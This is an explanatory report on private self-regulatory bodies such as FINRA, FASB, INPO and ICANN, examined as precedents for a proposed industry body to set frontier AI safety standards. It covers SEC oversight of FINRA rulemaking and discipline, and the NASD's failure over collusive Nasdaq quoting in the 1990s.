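# When states let private bodies write the rules: FINRA, accounting standard-setters, INPO and ICANN as precedents for frontier AI safety

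## What does it mean for a state to hand rule-making to a private body?

In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* backed a "FINRA for AI", a private body that would set safety standards for the companies that train the most capable AI models. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private nonprofit that writes rules for American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve its rules. In July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, named FINRA as his model in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Eastland and Cook then reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, citing unnamed sources, that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a similar plan.

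States have let private bodies write public rules many times. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) decides how American companies must report their profits, and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) does the same for much of the rest of the world. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sets standards for running US nuclear plants. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the system of internet addresses. All of these organizations are private and their rules affect the wider public, but they have quite different relationships with the state.

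### Delegated and entrepreneurial authority

In *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014), a study of environmental rules, the political scientist Jessica Green defines private authority as people outside government making rules or standards that others adopt. She draws a useful distinction between two kinds. In delegation, a state gives a private body power to make or apply rules, by statute, contract or formal recognition, and can take that power back. In what Green calls entrepreneurial authority, private bodies write rules on their own initiative and then have to persuade others to follow them.

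She gave an example of each from climate policy. Under the Kyoto Protocol, governments let rich countries count emission cuts they paid for in poorer ones, and governments accredited private auditing firms to verify that the cuts were real. The firms' authority came from governments. An environmental research institute and a business association wrote the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, now a common method for counting a company's emissions, without any government asking them to. Companies adopted it because it was useful and others were using it.

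When something goes wrong, a state can amend or withdraw a power it has delegated. An entrepreneurial body was never granted its power, so the only check on it is that its followers may leave. The accord on AI safety that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is closer to entrepreneurial rule-making than to delegation, although the government convened the meeting. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes voluntary commitments with no formal enforcement mechanism.

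Each of the American bodies has its own legal tie to the government:

- FINRA works by supervision under statute. Federal law authorizes it, and it may devise its own rules but the SEC must approve them, as the law professor Andrew Tuch explains in Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* (2026).
- FASB works by recognition. The SEC holds the legal power to set accounting rules for companies that sell shares to the public, and it accepts FASB's standards as authoritative.
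- INPO has official reliance. Nuclear utilities founded it themselves, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later came to lean on parts of its work.
- ICANN had a contract. From 1998 until 2016 it did its work under agreements with the US Department of Commerce.

Utilities set up INPO in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant, and no statute, contract or act of recognition gave it power over them. That makes it a test of Green's distinction between delegated and entrepreneurial authority. If utilities obeyed INPO as faithfully as brokers obey FINRA, then a grant of power matters less than one would expect. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could license and fine the same utilities throughout, and if INPO's influence over them depended on that, its authority was never purely entrepreneurial. ICANN moved from delegated to entrepreneurial authority, since it kept its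 job after its contract with the US government lapsed.

Loose comparisons tend to blur these ties. Google's paper groups FINRA with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, the American Medical Association, state bar associations and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and describes them all as private, industry-funded bodies that write and enforce binding rules on their members, subject to a government agency's veto. The description fits FINRA and the electricity body, whose rules for the power grid need the approval of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. It does not fit the American Medical Association, because doctors join it by choice and only state medical boards can take away a license to practice. It also fits the Accounting Oversight Board poorly, because the SEC appoints the board's members, so auditors do not regulate themselves through it. FINRA and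 the electricity body are supervised self-regulatory organizations (SROs), meaning that the industry's own body writes and enforces the rules while a government agency approves them and can overrule it.

### Why states do it, and what it costs them

Google, which would fall under the new body and help to pay for it, makes the usual case for private rule-makers. It argues that the technology moves too fast for ordinary bureaucracy, that a private body can pay market salaries and so hire people who understand the subject, and that such a body can get competitors to act together when none wants to move first. Hassabis adds that testing frontier models takes a lot of computing power as well as talent, and that industry should pay most of the cost.

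Expertise is the strongest of these reasons, because most people who understand trading desks or reactor control rooms work in them. The arguments about pay and funding are weaker, because Congress has allowed the SEC to pay above the normal civil service scale, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget in fees from the companies it licenses. A government can therefore charge an industry for its own regulation without handing rule-making to a private body. A private body can act faster because it avoids some of the procedure that slows an agency down, but much of that procedure exists so that outsiders can object before a rule takes effect.

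Other motives appear less often in white papers. A government that has promised not to regulate can let a private body do it, and Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*, thinks this is part of the idea's appeal for a Trump administration that has ruled out licensing AI. Firms also benefit. Rivals that agree on what they will and will not sell risk an antitrust case, and Le360 reports that an AI industry body would therefore need its own law. Firms may also prefer one predictable rule-maker to officials who intervene case by case. The alternative is for the state to make the rules itself. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants an agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could, from its first day, block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

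A state that delegates rule-making loses some control over the rules, which economists analyze as a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, who knows more about the task and wants something slightly different. If the result is disappointing, the principal cannot tell whether the cause was bad luck, lack of effort or the agent serving someone else. Homeowners have this problem with builders, but it is worse for an agency dealing with a private rule-maker, because the agency delegated to avoid having to know what the private body knows.

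A simple version of the models in David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999), a study of the US Congress, shows when a state should delegate rule-making. Suppose an agency has to decide how much cash a brokerage must hold for every $100 it owes, and its guesses typically miss the right figure by $4. A private body staffed from the trade knows the right figure exactly but sets it $2 too low, because idle cash earns little. If harm is the square of the error, the agency's rule does an average harm of 16 and the private body's rule does 4, so the agency should delegate. If the private body sets the figure $6 too low, the harm is 36 and the agency should set the rule itself. In general, if σ is the agency's typical error and b is the private body's bias, the agency should delegate when b² is smaller than σ², so the less the state knows, the more bias it should accept.

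The agency has to know b, which is difficult. An agency that cannot work out the right cash reserve will also struggle to see that the private body has set it $6 too low, so the ignorance that makes delegation attractive also makes its harm hard to see. States can narrow this gap in knowledge by reviewing each rule before it takes effect, inspecting the body's files, and listening to people who complain. They can also keep a backstop power to write or enforce the rule themselves if the private body does not. All of these take some of the time and expertise that delegation was supposed to save.

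A private rule-maker usually answers to the industry that funds it as well as to the state. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of serving the brokerage firms that fund it ahead of the small investors it exists to protect.

### Capture and accountability

Warren's complaint is an accusation of capture, which happens when rules or enforcement come to serve the regulated firms, or some of them, at the expense of the public they are meant to protect. The economist George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) is the classic statement of the idea. He argued that industries often want regulation because a state can do things they cannot, such as keep out newcomers, hold back rival products or fix prices. He tested this partly on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be tighter where railroads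 carried freight over short distances, which is where trucks threatened them most.

On this view, firms that ask for a regulator deserve as much suspicion as firms that resist one. According to Baker Botts, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned in 2026 against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would act as a "moat" against competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, told CNBC that a small group of AI companies should not set the rules for everybody. Both men were worried that some firms would capture the rules at the expense of others, a risk that is easy to miss if one treats the industry as a single interest.

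Stigler's theory makes capture easy to allege, since almost any rule helps somebody in the industry. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore asked for more evidence in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). In their definition, regulation is captured only if the industry's own intent and action repeatedly turn it away from the public interest and toward the industry's. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry set out to cause this shift and plausibly did.

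Few accusations pass this test. Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it gave the label to no firm. SLCG, working from public records of complaints and regulatory events, thought that at least 13 firms had earned it. The analysis gives an account of what the public interest required, one that is open to dispute, and shows FINRA falling short of it. But it offers no evidence that brokers lobbied for the result, which caution, slow procedure or a disagreement about the criteria could also explain.

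The strict test can also miss what James Kwak, writing in the same book, called cultural capture, in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does because they share its background and social circle and respect its leading figures. No one has to plan it. A private body that hires from the industry and has industry members on its board is exposed to it.

Accountability is the main defense against all this, but people often use the word for something weaker. A body is accountable when someone outside it can demand reasons for its decisions and impose consequences. Publishing a report provides reasons but no consequences. An internal review can be thorough and still give outsiders no power over the body. Under the White House accord, for example, a committee of each company's own board reviews the audits and enforces the repairs. It also matters who the outsiders are. A private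 rule-maker may be thoroughly accountable to its member firms, who can question its staff and vote on its budget, but hardly accountable at all to the investors or neighbors it is there to protect.

### Writing, checking and punishing

People often conflate three jobs under the term "self-regulation": writing the rules, checking whether firms comply, and punishing those that do not. The American bodies divide these jobs differently.

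| Body | Who writes the rules | Who checks compliance | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | FINRA, with SEC approval | FINRA's examiners, alongside the SEC | FINRA, by fine, suspension or expulsion; the SEC hears appeals |
| FASB | FASB | Each company's auditor; SEC staff who review filings | The SEC and the courts |
| INPO | INPO | INPO's visiting teams | Legal penalties rest with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
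| ICANN | ICANN, through its policy process | ICANN, under its contracts with domain-name companies | ICANN, by suspending or ending a contract |

FASB is a standard-setter, which means it writes technical standards but does not punish those who break them. This limits how it can fail, since firms can lobby it for a soft standard but cannot ask it to overlook a violation. FINRA can fail at any of the three jobs, and it may write strict rules but enforce them weakly. According to Kahn, Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply properly.

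A state can take back one of the jobs it has given a private body and leave the rest. *Letting the CAT in*, in the National Law Review, reports that the SEC proposed this in November 2026 for the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that lets regulators trace orders and trades across the US stock and options markets. FINRA and the exchanges run the database jointly, and the SEC concluded that ownership by 29 separate organizations had made it hard to administer. Under the proposal, the SEC would control the database and pay for it with money from Congress, while FINRA would still write and enforce the general rules for brokers.

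### Five questions for any private rule-maker

Two organizations with the same kind of charter can treat the public very differently, so a body's legal form is a poor guide to its behavior. Five questions are more informative.

1. Who can veto a rule? A supervising agency that can reject or rewrite a rule is in a stronger position than one that can only complain. It matters as well whether the agency can act when the private body writes no rule at all, since a veto is useless against silence.
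2. Who sits on the board? An independent board member has no material business tie to the regulated firms; FINRA's term is "public governor". The proportion of such members counts, and so does who picks them. Google's plan for AI would mix independent directors with industry representatives, without saying how many of each.
3. Who pays? Nearly all these bodies live on industry money. A compulsory fee gives firms less of a hold than a contribution they can stop, and the hold is greatest when a few large firms supply most of the budget.
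4. Who can punish, and how hard? Punishment can mean a fine, expulsion from the trade or the loss of a contract. Where the private body has no penalties of its own, one has to find out who does, and whether they ever use them.
5. What can outsiders see? Complaints from the public are the cheapest form of oversight a state has, but people can complain only about what they can find out. Secrecy sometimes has good reasons behind it. Google wants audit reports on AI companies to go to the new body in confidence, on the ground that published security findings would help attackers and expose trade secrets. Anyone outside would then have to take the body's word for what the auditors found.

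## How does FINRA make rules that bind every US broker?

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires a firm that buys and sells securities for the American public to register with the SEC and to join a registered securities association. Section 15A of the Act sets the terms on which the SEC may register an association, and FINRA is the only one open to ordinary brokers. A firm that trades only on a stock exchange it belongs to does not have to join. FINRA's rules bind its members because they are conditions of membership, and a firm without membership cannot deal with the public. FINRA can therefore close a business by expelling it.

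FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, which comes from industry fees, according to Thomas (2026) in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Congress has lately given the SEC about $2.1 billion a year, so Thomas is generous in calling FINRA's budget almost as large. FINRA charges each firm a share of its gross income, a fee for every person the firm registers, a tiny levy on share sales, and fees for reviewing documents. Firms cannot withhold these payments in protest.

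FINRA also keeps the fines it collects. Thomas lists this among the unresolved complaints, because a regulator that spends its own fines has a reason to levy them. FINRA's financial principles keep fines out of pay decisions and reserve the money for projects the board approves, which reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

### Who sits on the board

FINRA's by-laws require public governors, its independent board members, to outnumber industry governors. In Section 15A, Congress required only that members have a fair say in choosing directors and that one or more directors represent investors and the companies that issue securities. The public majority therefore depends on the by-laws, though FINRA must file any change to them with the SEC.

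Ten of the roughly two dozen seats on FINRA's board belong to the industry. Small member firms elect three of these governors, mid-size firms one and large firms three. The board appoints the other three from particular parts of the industry, such as fund companies. It also appoints the public governors, on the advice of its own nominating committee, so neither the SEC nor any investor group picks them.

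FINRA's chairman can come from the industry. According to FINRA (2026), its chairman in May was Scott Curtis, chief operating officer of the brokerage group Raymond James Financial. He told member firms at the annual conference that he strongly believed in self-regulation.

### One rule, from draft to filing

A proposal about fraud against older investors shows how FINRA makes a rule. Since 2018, FINRA's Rule 2165 has let a brokerage freeze a payment if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or older, or a younger adult too impaired to protect their own interests. Since 2022, the rule has also covered trades. The freeze lasts 15 to 25 business days, and the firm can add another 30 once it has reported the matter to a state agency or a court, for a maximum of 55 business days, or 11 weeks. Firms complained that agencies often had not finished investigating by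 then, and sometimes had not even replied.

FINRA's staff get ideas for rules from firms, investors, the SEC and FINRA's own committees. As FINRA describes the process, staff draft a proposal with in-house economists, who estimate its costs, and then take it to advisory committees. One committee of small firms and another of large firms both review the proposal before the board does. Outsiders usually have no part in this stage, though in this case FINRA had already asked the public for ideas in 2025.

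The board votes next, before most outsiders have seen the text. It can publish the proposal for comment or send it directly to the SEC. In December 2025, FINRA announced that it would seek comment on the fraud proposal but go directly to the SEC with a plan to give collective trust funds, which pool retirement savings, easier access to new share issues.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) followed in January and left two months for comment. FINRA proposed three changes:

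- Firms could extend a freeze under Rule 2165 three times more, by 30 business days each time, up to 145 business days or 29 weeks. For each extension, the firm would have to chase the authority for news, have received no answer and still believe that exploitation was going on.
- A new Rule 2166 would let firms delay a transaction for up to five business days if they reasonably suspected fraud against a customer of any age. FINRA called this a "speed bump".
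- Firms could use the term "emergency contact" for the person a customer names for them to call when something looks wrong. In a 2024 survey, only 42 percent of investors said they had named one.

Rule 2166 is a safe harbor that would protect a firm from charges of breaking other FINRA rules if it uses the delay properly. The rule would not oblige any firm to act. SIFMA (2026), the main lobby for large securities firms, backed it on those terms and asked FINRA to state in the rule that firms could ignore the safe harbor and rely on their customer contracts.

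The American Securities Association, which represents smaller, regional brokerages, was less satisfied. It argued that 145 days would be excessive in many cases and could lock older people out of their own money. InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026) reports that it suggested partial freezes or closer monitoring instead. For Rule 2166, it wanted to keep five days, with one or two short extensions if law enforcement asked for them.

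NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, supported the changes but wanted clear oversight requirements and guidance on what counts as a "reasonable belief". PIABA (2026), whose members represent investors in disputes with brokers, told FINRA that it needed to go further. Fitapelli, a lawyer for elderly customers, wrote in *Marc Fitapelli Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-02* from his experience of often seeing how firms' discretionary decisions affect them after the money has gone. By contrast, Singer, another securities lawyer, called protection for older investors overdue but thought the changes were poorly drafted and saw a threat to customers' and firms' right to due process.

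FINRA had doubled the speed bump to 10 business days by the time it filed the proposal with the SEC on August 13, 2026. Both firms and advocacy groups had asked for a longer hold, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026), and FINRA acknowledged in the filing that a longer delay ties up customers' assets. It kept the 145-day limit, which the regional firms had objected to most.

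The comments influenced FINRA, and an industry group did not simply get its way. But both kinds of hold remain optional, so a firm that lets a suspicious withdrawal go through breaks neither rule. For a customer whose broker did nothing, that is the most important gap.

### What the SEC does with a filing

FINRA posts each filing on its website within two business days and explains there any changes it made to the proposal after comments. The SEC then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and usually allows 21 days for a second round of comments. SEC staff can ask FINRA for amendments at any point. The SEC had not yet published the fraud filing when FINRA (2026) announced it on August 19.

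Under Section 19 of the Exchange Act, the SEC must approve a proposed rule if it finds the rule consistent with the Act, and must disapprove it if it cannot make that finding. The Act's requirements include protecting investors and avoiding needless burdens on competition. The SEC cannot reject a rule merely because it would have written a different one, but it must check the private body's claims for itself. In *Susquehanna International Group v. SEC* (2017), a federal appeals court sent back the SEC's approval of a funding plan for the Options Clearing Corporation, another SRO, because the SEC had relied on the corporation's own analysis without testing it.

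Congress also set deadlines for the SEC. Within 45 days of a proposed rule's publication, or 90 with an extension, the SEC must approve the rule, disapprove it or open formal proceedings. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. If it misses the deadline, the rule counts as approved. An overworked or divided SEC therefore cannot block a rule by failing to act, but a bad rule could also pass because the SEC did not decide in time.

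Most SEC decisions come sooner. On December 29, 2025, FINRA filed a rule to replace its old limits on day trading, including a $25,000 minimum balance. The SEC approved it 106 days later, on April 14, in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2026). The exemption for collective trust funds took longer. According to FINRA, the SEC opened proceedings on July 9. It took comments and then rebuttals until mid-August, and approved the exemption on October 2.

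FINRA's work on a rule revision comes before the SEC's and can add months. Thomas writes that a full revision often takes a few months, which is fair for the SEC's part alone. The fraud proposal was filed eight months after the board's vote. If the SEC published it at the start of September 2026, the deadline for a decision would be the end of April 2027, about 16 months after the vote.

### Rules that take effect at once

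Many rule changes do not need the SEC's advance approval. Under section 19(b)(3)(A) of the Act, a rule takes effect when FINRA files it if it interprets an existing rule, sets a fee or concerns only FINRA's own administration. SEC rules also let noncontroversial changes take effect without approval, usually after a short wait. The public can still comment, and the SEC has 60 days to suspend the change and open proceedings on whether to approve it.

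Some of these changes are small and technical. One from November 2026, listed on the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page, adapts a FINRA rule on market volatility to overnight trading. Others set fees, which firms watch most closely. In April 2026 FINRA used this route to charge firms for the Consolidated Audit Trail, the trading database that the SEC has since proposed to take over. The main charge was one dollar per million shares. FINRA acted on a decision by the company that runs the database, and the charge took effect before anyone outside could object.

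### Writing the rule without FINRA

Section 19(c) also lets the SEC add to, delete or strike down an SRO's rules without waiting for a filing, provided that it publishes the text and its reasons, hears objections and adopts the change as a formal rule of its own. It has seldom done so. Its best-known attempt, a 1988 rule, barred exchanges and FINRA's predecessor from listing companies that cut the voting rights of existing shareholders. A federal appeals court threw the rule out in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990), holding that Congress had not given the SEC control over how companies divide votes among shareholders.

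As a backstop, the SEC can regulate brokers directly, which is usually easier. In 2019 it adopted Regulation Best Interest, which requires brokers to put a retail customer's interests ahead of their own when they recommend an investment. FINRA then narrowed its own, weaker rule on suitable recommendations so that it no longer covered those subject to the SEC's rule.

### How often the SEC refuses

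Neither the SEC nor FINRA appears to publish a rejection rate for FINRA's filings. FINRA makes few of them, and numbers them in order through the year. The one from December 29, 2025 was number 17, and the one on the SEC's list for November 23, 2026 was number 28. The exchanges send the SEC far more, and Thomas notes that SEC commissioners struggle to keep up with the total.

The SEC rarely refuses a FINRA rule outright, but counting refusals would miss most of the SEC's influence, because FINRA can withdraw a filing that is likely to be refused. In 2021 it withdrew a plan to change how arbitrators decide whether to remove customer complaints from a broker's public record. FINRA filed a stricter version in 2022, and the SEC approved it the following year.

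Amendments are a better sign of the SEC's influence. Besides the day-trading rule and the trust-fund exemption, the SEC approved two other substantial FINRA rules in 2026. One limited the outside work brokers must report to investment-related activities (WilmerHale, *SEC Approves FINRA's New "Outside Activities" Rule*, 2026). The other let brokers show some clients projected returns (Mondaq, *FINRA Opens The Door To Projected Returns*). FINRA had amended all four rules after filing them. Four rules are too few to estimate a rate, and an outsider often cannot tell whether an amendment came from the SEC's staff, comment letters or FINRA itself. Still, the SEC seems to shape rules mostly by asking for changes before it votes.

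### A disciplinary case

FINRA examines its members regularly, and more often when it sees more risk. It also warns firms about problems found through its market surveillance so they can fix them without a formal case. Three types of check added to this program led firms to resolve 602 alerts in 2025. More serious matters go to FINRA's enforcement department.

FINRA's investigators rely mainly on Rule 8210, which requires member firms and their staff to hand over documents and testify. A broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. Thomas points out that because FINRA is a private body, the people it investigates lack the Fifth Amendment protection against self-incrimination that they have against the government.

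When the investigation ends, FINRA's lawyers review whether the evidence is sufficient. They then tell the firm or broker which charges they have in mind and what the main evidence is, in a conversation known as a Wells call. The National Law Review's *FINRA Enforcement Review Calls for Major Reforms* describes this as normally the first point at which the accused can contest the charges in writing, and FINRA now allows 30 days for it. Most cases settle here. If a case does not, it goes through these stages:

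1. A hearing panel decides it. A hearing officer, who is a FINRA lawyer from an office separate from enforcement, sits with two panelists who usually come from the industry.
2. Either side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee with at least as many members from outside the industry as from inside it. The council can raise a penalty as well as lower it, and the board may review its decision.
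3. The firm or broker can then ask the SEC for review within 30 days. The SEC makes its own judgment of the facts and can reduce or cancel the penalty, but cannot increase it.
4. A federal appeals court can review the SEC's order.

An appeal to the SEC suspends a fine, but it does not automatically suspend an expulsion or a lifetime bar, so a firm can be out of business before any government official reviews its case. A federal appeals court limited one form of this power in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024).

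Recent pressure for reform has come from the accused. FINRA hired two outside experts, former SEC commissioner Troy Paredes and law professor Paul Eckert, who published 24 recommendations in June 2026. According to Mondaq's *FINRA's Review Of Its Enforcement Program*, they proposed that a neutral decision-maker hear firms' objections to burdensome Rule 8210 requests and that FINRA adopt a general five-year time limit on charges. These protections are reasonable, but they do not address the complaint that some large firms find it cheaper to pay FINRA's fines than to comply. Appeal rights also favor the accused. A firm that loses before a hearing panel has three more chances to overturn the result, while a customer who thinks FINRA wrongly dropped a case cannot appeal and can only hope that the SEC or a state regulator takes it up.

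### FINRA and the five questions

The SEC can veto any FINRA rule and can write its own where FINRA has none. Public governors hold the majority on the board, but the board chooses them. Firms must pay the fees that fund FINRA. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel, and the SEC can overturn the penalty. FINRA publishes its filings, the comment letters and a quarterly agenda of rules in preparation. FINRA's (2026) October agenda included a plan on account-transfer fraud that staff were still drafting. Outsiders can see much less of its enforcement, because the federal Freedom of Information Act does not cover FINRA and it seldom explains why it closed a case without charges.

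## When did securities self-regulation fail, and what did Congress and the SEC change?

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC but left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, wanted the exchanges to take the lead in regulation. In a remark quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", and he hoped the government would never have to use it.

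In March 1938 the brokerage of Richard Whitney, a former president of the New York Stock Exchange, collapsed, and it turned out that he had been stealing customers' securities. Under pressure from SEC chairman William O. Douglas, the exchange adopted a new constitution that gave it a paid president and some governors from outside the securities industry.

Congress extended the model that same year to the over-the-counter market, where much trading took place away from the exchanges and dealers agreed on prices by telephone. The Maloney Act of 1938 let dealers form associations to police this market under SEC oversight, and in 1939 they set up the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor. The law barred the association from fixing minimum profits. Membership was voluntary, but members could deny outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so firms that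 sold new share issues had little choice but to join. Congress did not generally require membership until 1983, according to lobbyist Joseph Hoefer's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

### The gaps that led to 1975

SEC staff sent Congress a long study of the securities markets in 1963. They found that some dealers in the over-the-counter market refused to trade at the prices they had quoted, traded for themselves ahead of their customers, and blackballed rivals. Committees of members set some prices, with wide spreads between what dealers paid for a share and what they sold it for. Staff also warned that several dealers quoting the same share could give a false appearance of competition, because traders were "holding hands", which ranged from sharing information about customers to secretly investing together.

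Until 1975, the SEC could generally do little about an SRO that tolerated this except end its registration or write a rule itself, according to the SEC's August 1996 report on the NASD. In 1966 it moved against the San Francisco Mining Exchange, which had repeatedly failed to enforce its rules, but a threat to close the New York Stock Exchange would not have been credible.

The New York Stock Exchange regulated its members poorly in the late 1960s. Trading volume overwhelmed brokers who still moved paper certificates by hand, and many firms failed, some after the exchange had let them operate with too little capital. The exchange also still fixed the minimum commissions its members charged the public.

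The Securities Acts Amendments of 1975 moved a good deal of power to the SEC:

- The exchanges had to submit nearly all rule changes for the SEC's approval, under the filing procedure that FINRA still follows.
- The SEC could rewrite an SRO's rules on its own initiative and review its disciplinary decisions.
- SROs had a legal duty to enforce securities law and their own rules against their members, and the SEC could censure or restrict a body that failed in it.

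The intermediate penalties let the SEC punish an SRO without destroying it, but the agency used them sparingly. Its 1996 report listed four earlier cases: two in 1980 against stock exchanges, one in 1989 against an options exchange, and one in 1992 against a clearing house, which paid $2 million. None was against the NASD.

### Seventy stocks without odd eighths

The NASD opened Nasdaq, an electronic system for quoting over-the-counter shares, in 1971. By the mid-1990s Nasdaq was the second-largest stock market in the United States, and the NASD owned and policed it. Dealers known as market makers each posted a bid, the price at which they would buy a share, and an ask, the price at which they would sell it. Small customers usually bought at the lowest ask and sold at the highest bid.

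At the time, most share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, compared 1991 quotes for 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks with quotes for similar stocks on the New York and American exchanges. Dealers who set prices independently should use odd eighths, such as $20 1/8 or $20 3/8, about as often as even ones. For 70 of the 100 Nasdaq stocks, including Apple, odd eighths were almost absent. Without odd eighths, the gap between the best bid and the best ask could not be smaller than 25 cents.

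Christie and Schultz looked for innocent explanations. Another economist, Lawrence Harris, had argued that traders round prices to make bargaining quicker, but rounding, trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads could not account for the pattern. That left the possibility that dealers were colluding without an explicit agreement.

Suppose the best bid for a share is $20 and the best ask is $20.25. A dealer that buys 1,000 shares from one customer and sells 1,000 to another at those prices keeps $250. If a rival raises the best bid to $20.125, the seller receives $125 more and the dealer keeps only $125.

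Unlike dealers in most markets, Nasdaq dealers had little reason to offer better prices. Firms usually filled their own customers' orders at the best posted price, whichever dealer had posted it, and some paid other brokers to send them orders. A dealer who narrowed the spread therefore attracted few new customers and cut every dealer's profit per trade, including its own. One trader with 35 years' experience told SEC investigators that narrowing the spread would have been "cutting off your nose to spite your face".

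The SEC reconstructed Nasdaq dealers' quoting convention from testimony, trading data and thousands of hours of taped telephone calls. Dealers whose bid and ask for a stock were 75 cents or more apart quoted it only in even eighths of a dollar. If the gap was smaller, they could use every eighth. Before May 1994, more than 3,200 stocks fit this pattern, over 80 percent of the American companies' stocks in Nasdaq's main tier. Traders who broke the convention got harassing calls from other firms, some of which stopped trading with them. Many in the trade described the convention as an "ethic" or a tradition.

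The SEC's most telling comparison involved Instinet, a private trading system where the same dealers could post prices anonymously without changing their obligations to the public. In stocks they quoted only in even eighths on Nasdaq, they used odd and even eighths almost equally on Instinet. About 85 percent of all their Instinet quotes were better than the best price on Nasdaq.

Newspapers reported the academic study on May 26 and 27, 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reported that on May 27, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began quoting odd eighths far more often, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Apple followed on the next trading day. Publicity may not have been the only cause, since NASD officials had met dealers at the investment bank Bear Stearns on May 24 and urged them to narrow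 their spreads.

Some economists still doubted that dealers had colluded. Paul Godek, in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (1996), attributed the missing odd-eighth quotes to brokers steering orders to favored dealers regardless of the prices those dealers quoted. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied companies that moved their shares from Nasdaq to an exchange. After the move, spreads dropped sharply for stocks whose dealers had avoided odd eighths and hardly changed for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the stocks with missing odd eighths cost more to trade. Barclay disclosed that he was consulting for investors who were suing the dealers.

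Godek and the SEC both thought that captive orders gave dealers a reason to keep to the convention. They differed over whether dealers enforced it, and the tapes and testimony support the SEC's view. The Justice Department ran its own antitrust investigation and found no evidence that the dealers had ever made an express agreement.

### Why the NASD did not act

NASD staff heard about the convention in June 1990, four years before newspapers reported it. The NASD's Trading Committee was discussing a 1989 letter in which the New York Stock Exchange argued to a Nasdaq company that its shares would trade more cheaply in New York. With NASD lawyers and market surveillance staff present, one member described the "ethic" against narrowing spreads, and two others said that dealers who tried it would get telephone calls. The committee decided to leave the matter to a traders' association in New York.

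In 1992 a senior NASD executive studied the problem and sent a memorandum to the association's top management. He noted the absence of odd-eighth quotes and the peer pressure, and recommended that the NASD protect dealers who competed on price. The NASD opened no investigation. When the academic study came out in 1994, the NASD publicly denied the problem and commissioned economic research to discredit the findings. One research contract had given it the right to block publication in return for paying the economist $1,000.

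The SEC traced this inaction partly to the NASD's structure. Member firms held a guaranteed majority on its board, and market makers dominated the Trading Committee, which proposed trading rules. Local committees of members decided whether staff could bring a disciplinary case and then judged it. Owning Nasdaq also distorted the NASD's priorities, because its managers treated wide spreads mainly as a handicap in competing with the New York Stock Exchange for listings.

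Enforcement also favored the dealers. They disliked a group of firms that used Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders to trade quickly against slow quotes. The NASD set up a separate telephone number for complaints about those firms and subjected the firms to special examinations. When staff brought a disciplinary case against a firm in 1992, a senior executive congratulated them on their service to "our market maker customers and the individual investor". Customers and brokers whom a dealer had refused to serve at its posted price had to file a written complaint and could wait months. From 1991 to 1994 the NASD brought six formal cases over such refusals against firms that also belonged to the New York exchange, a group that included the largest firms. In 1995, once the SEC was asking questions, it brought 13.

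This episode comes closer than almost any other to meeting Carpenter and Moss's strict test for capture. Federal law required free and open competition, so the public interest was clear. The NASD had evidence that its members were suppressing competition, and a committee of those members declined to pursue it. But most of the documents show people who thought they were following professional custom, which is closer to Kwak's cultural capture than to a plot.

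### The settlement and the reforms

On the day it published its report, the SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The NASD agreed to spend an additional $100 million over five years on market surveillance, examinations and enforcement. The Justice Department had settled with 24 dealers in July 1996, requiring them to record and sample their traders' calls. The dealers settled investors' class actions for just over $1 billion, and a federal court approved the settlement in 1998.

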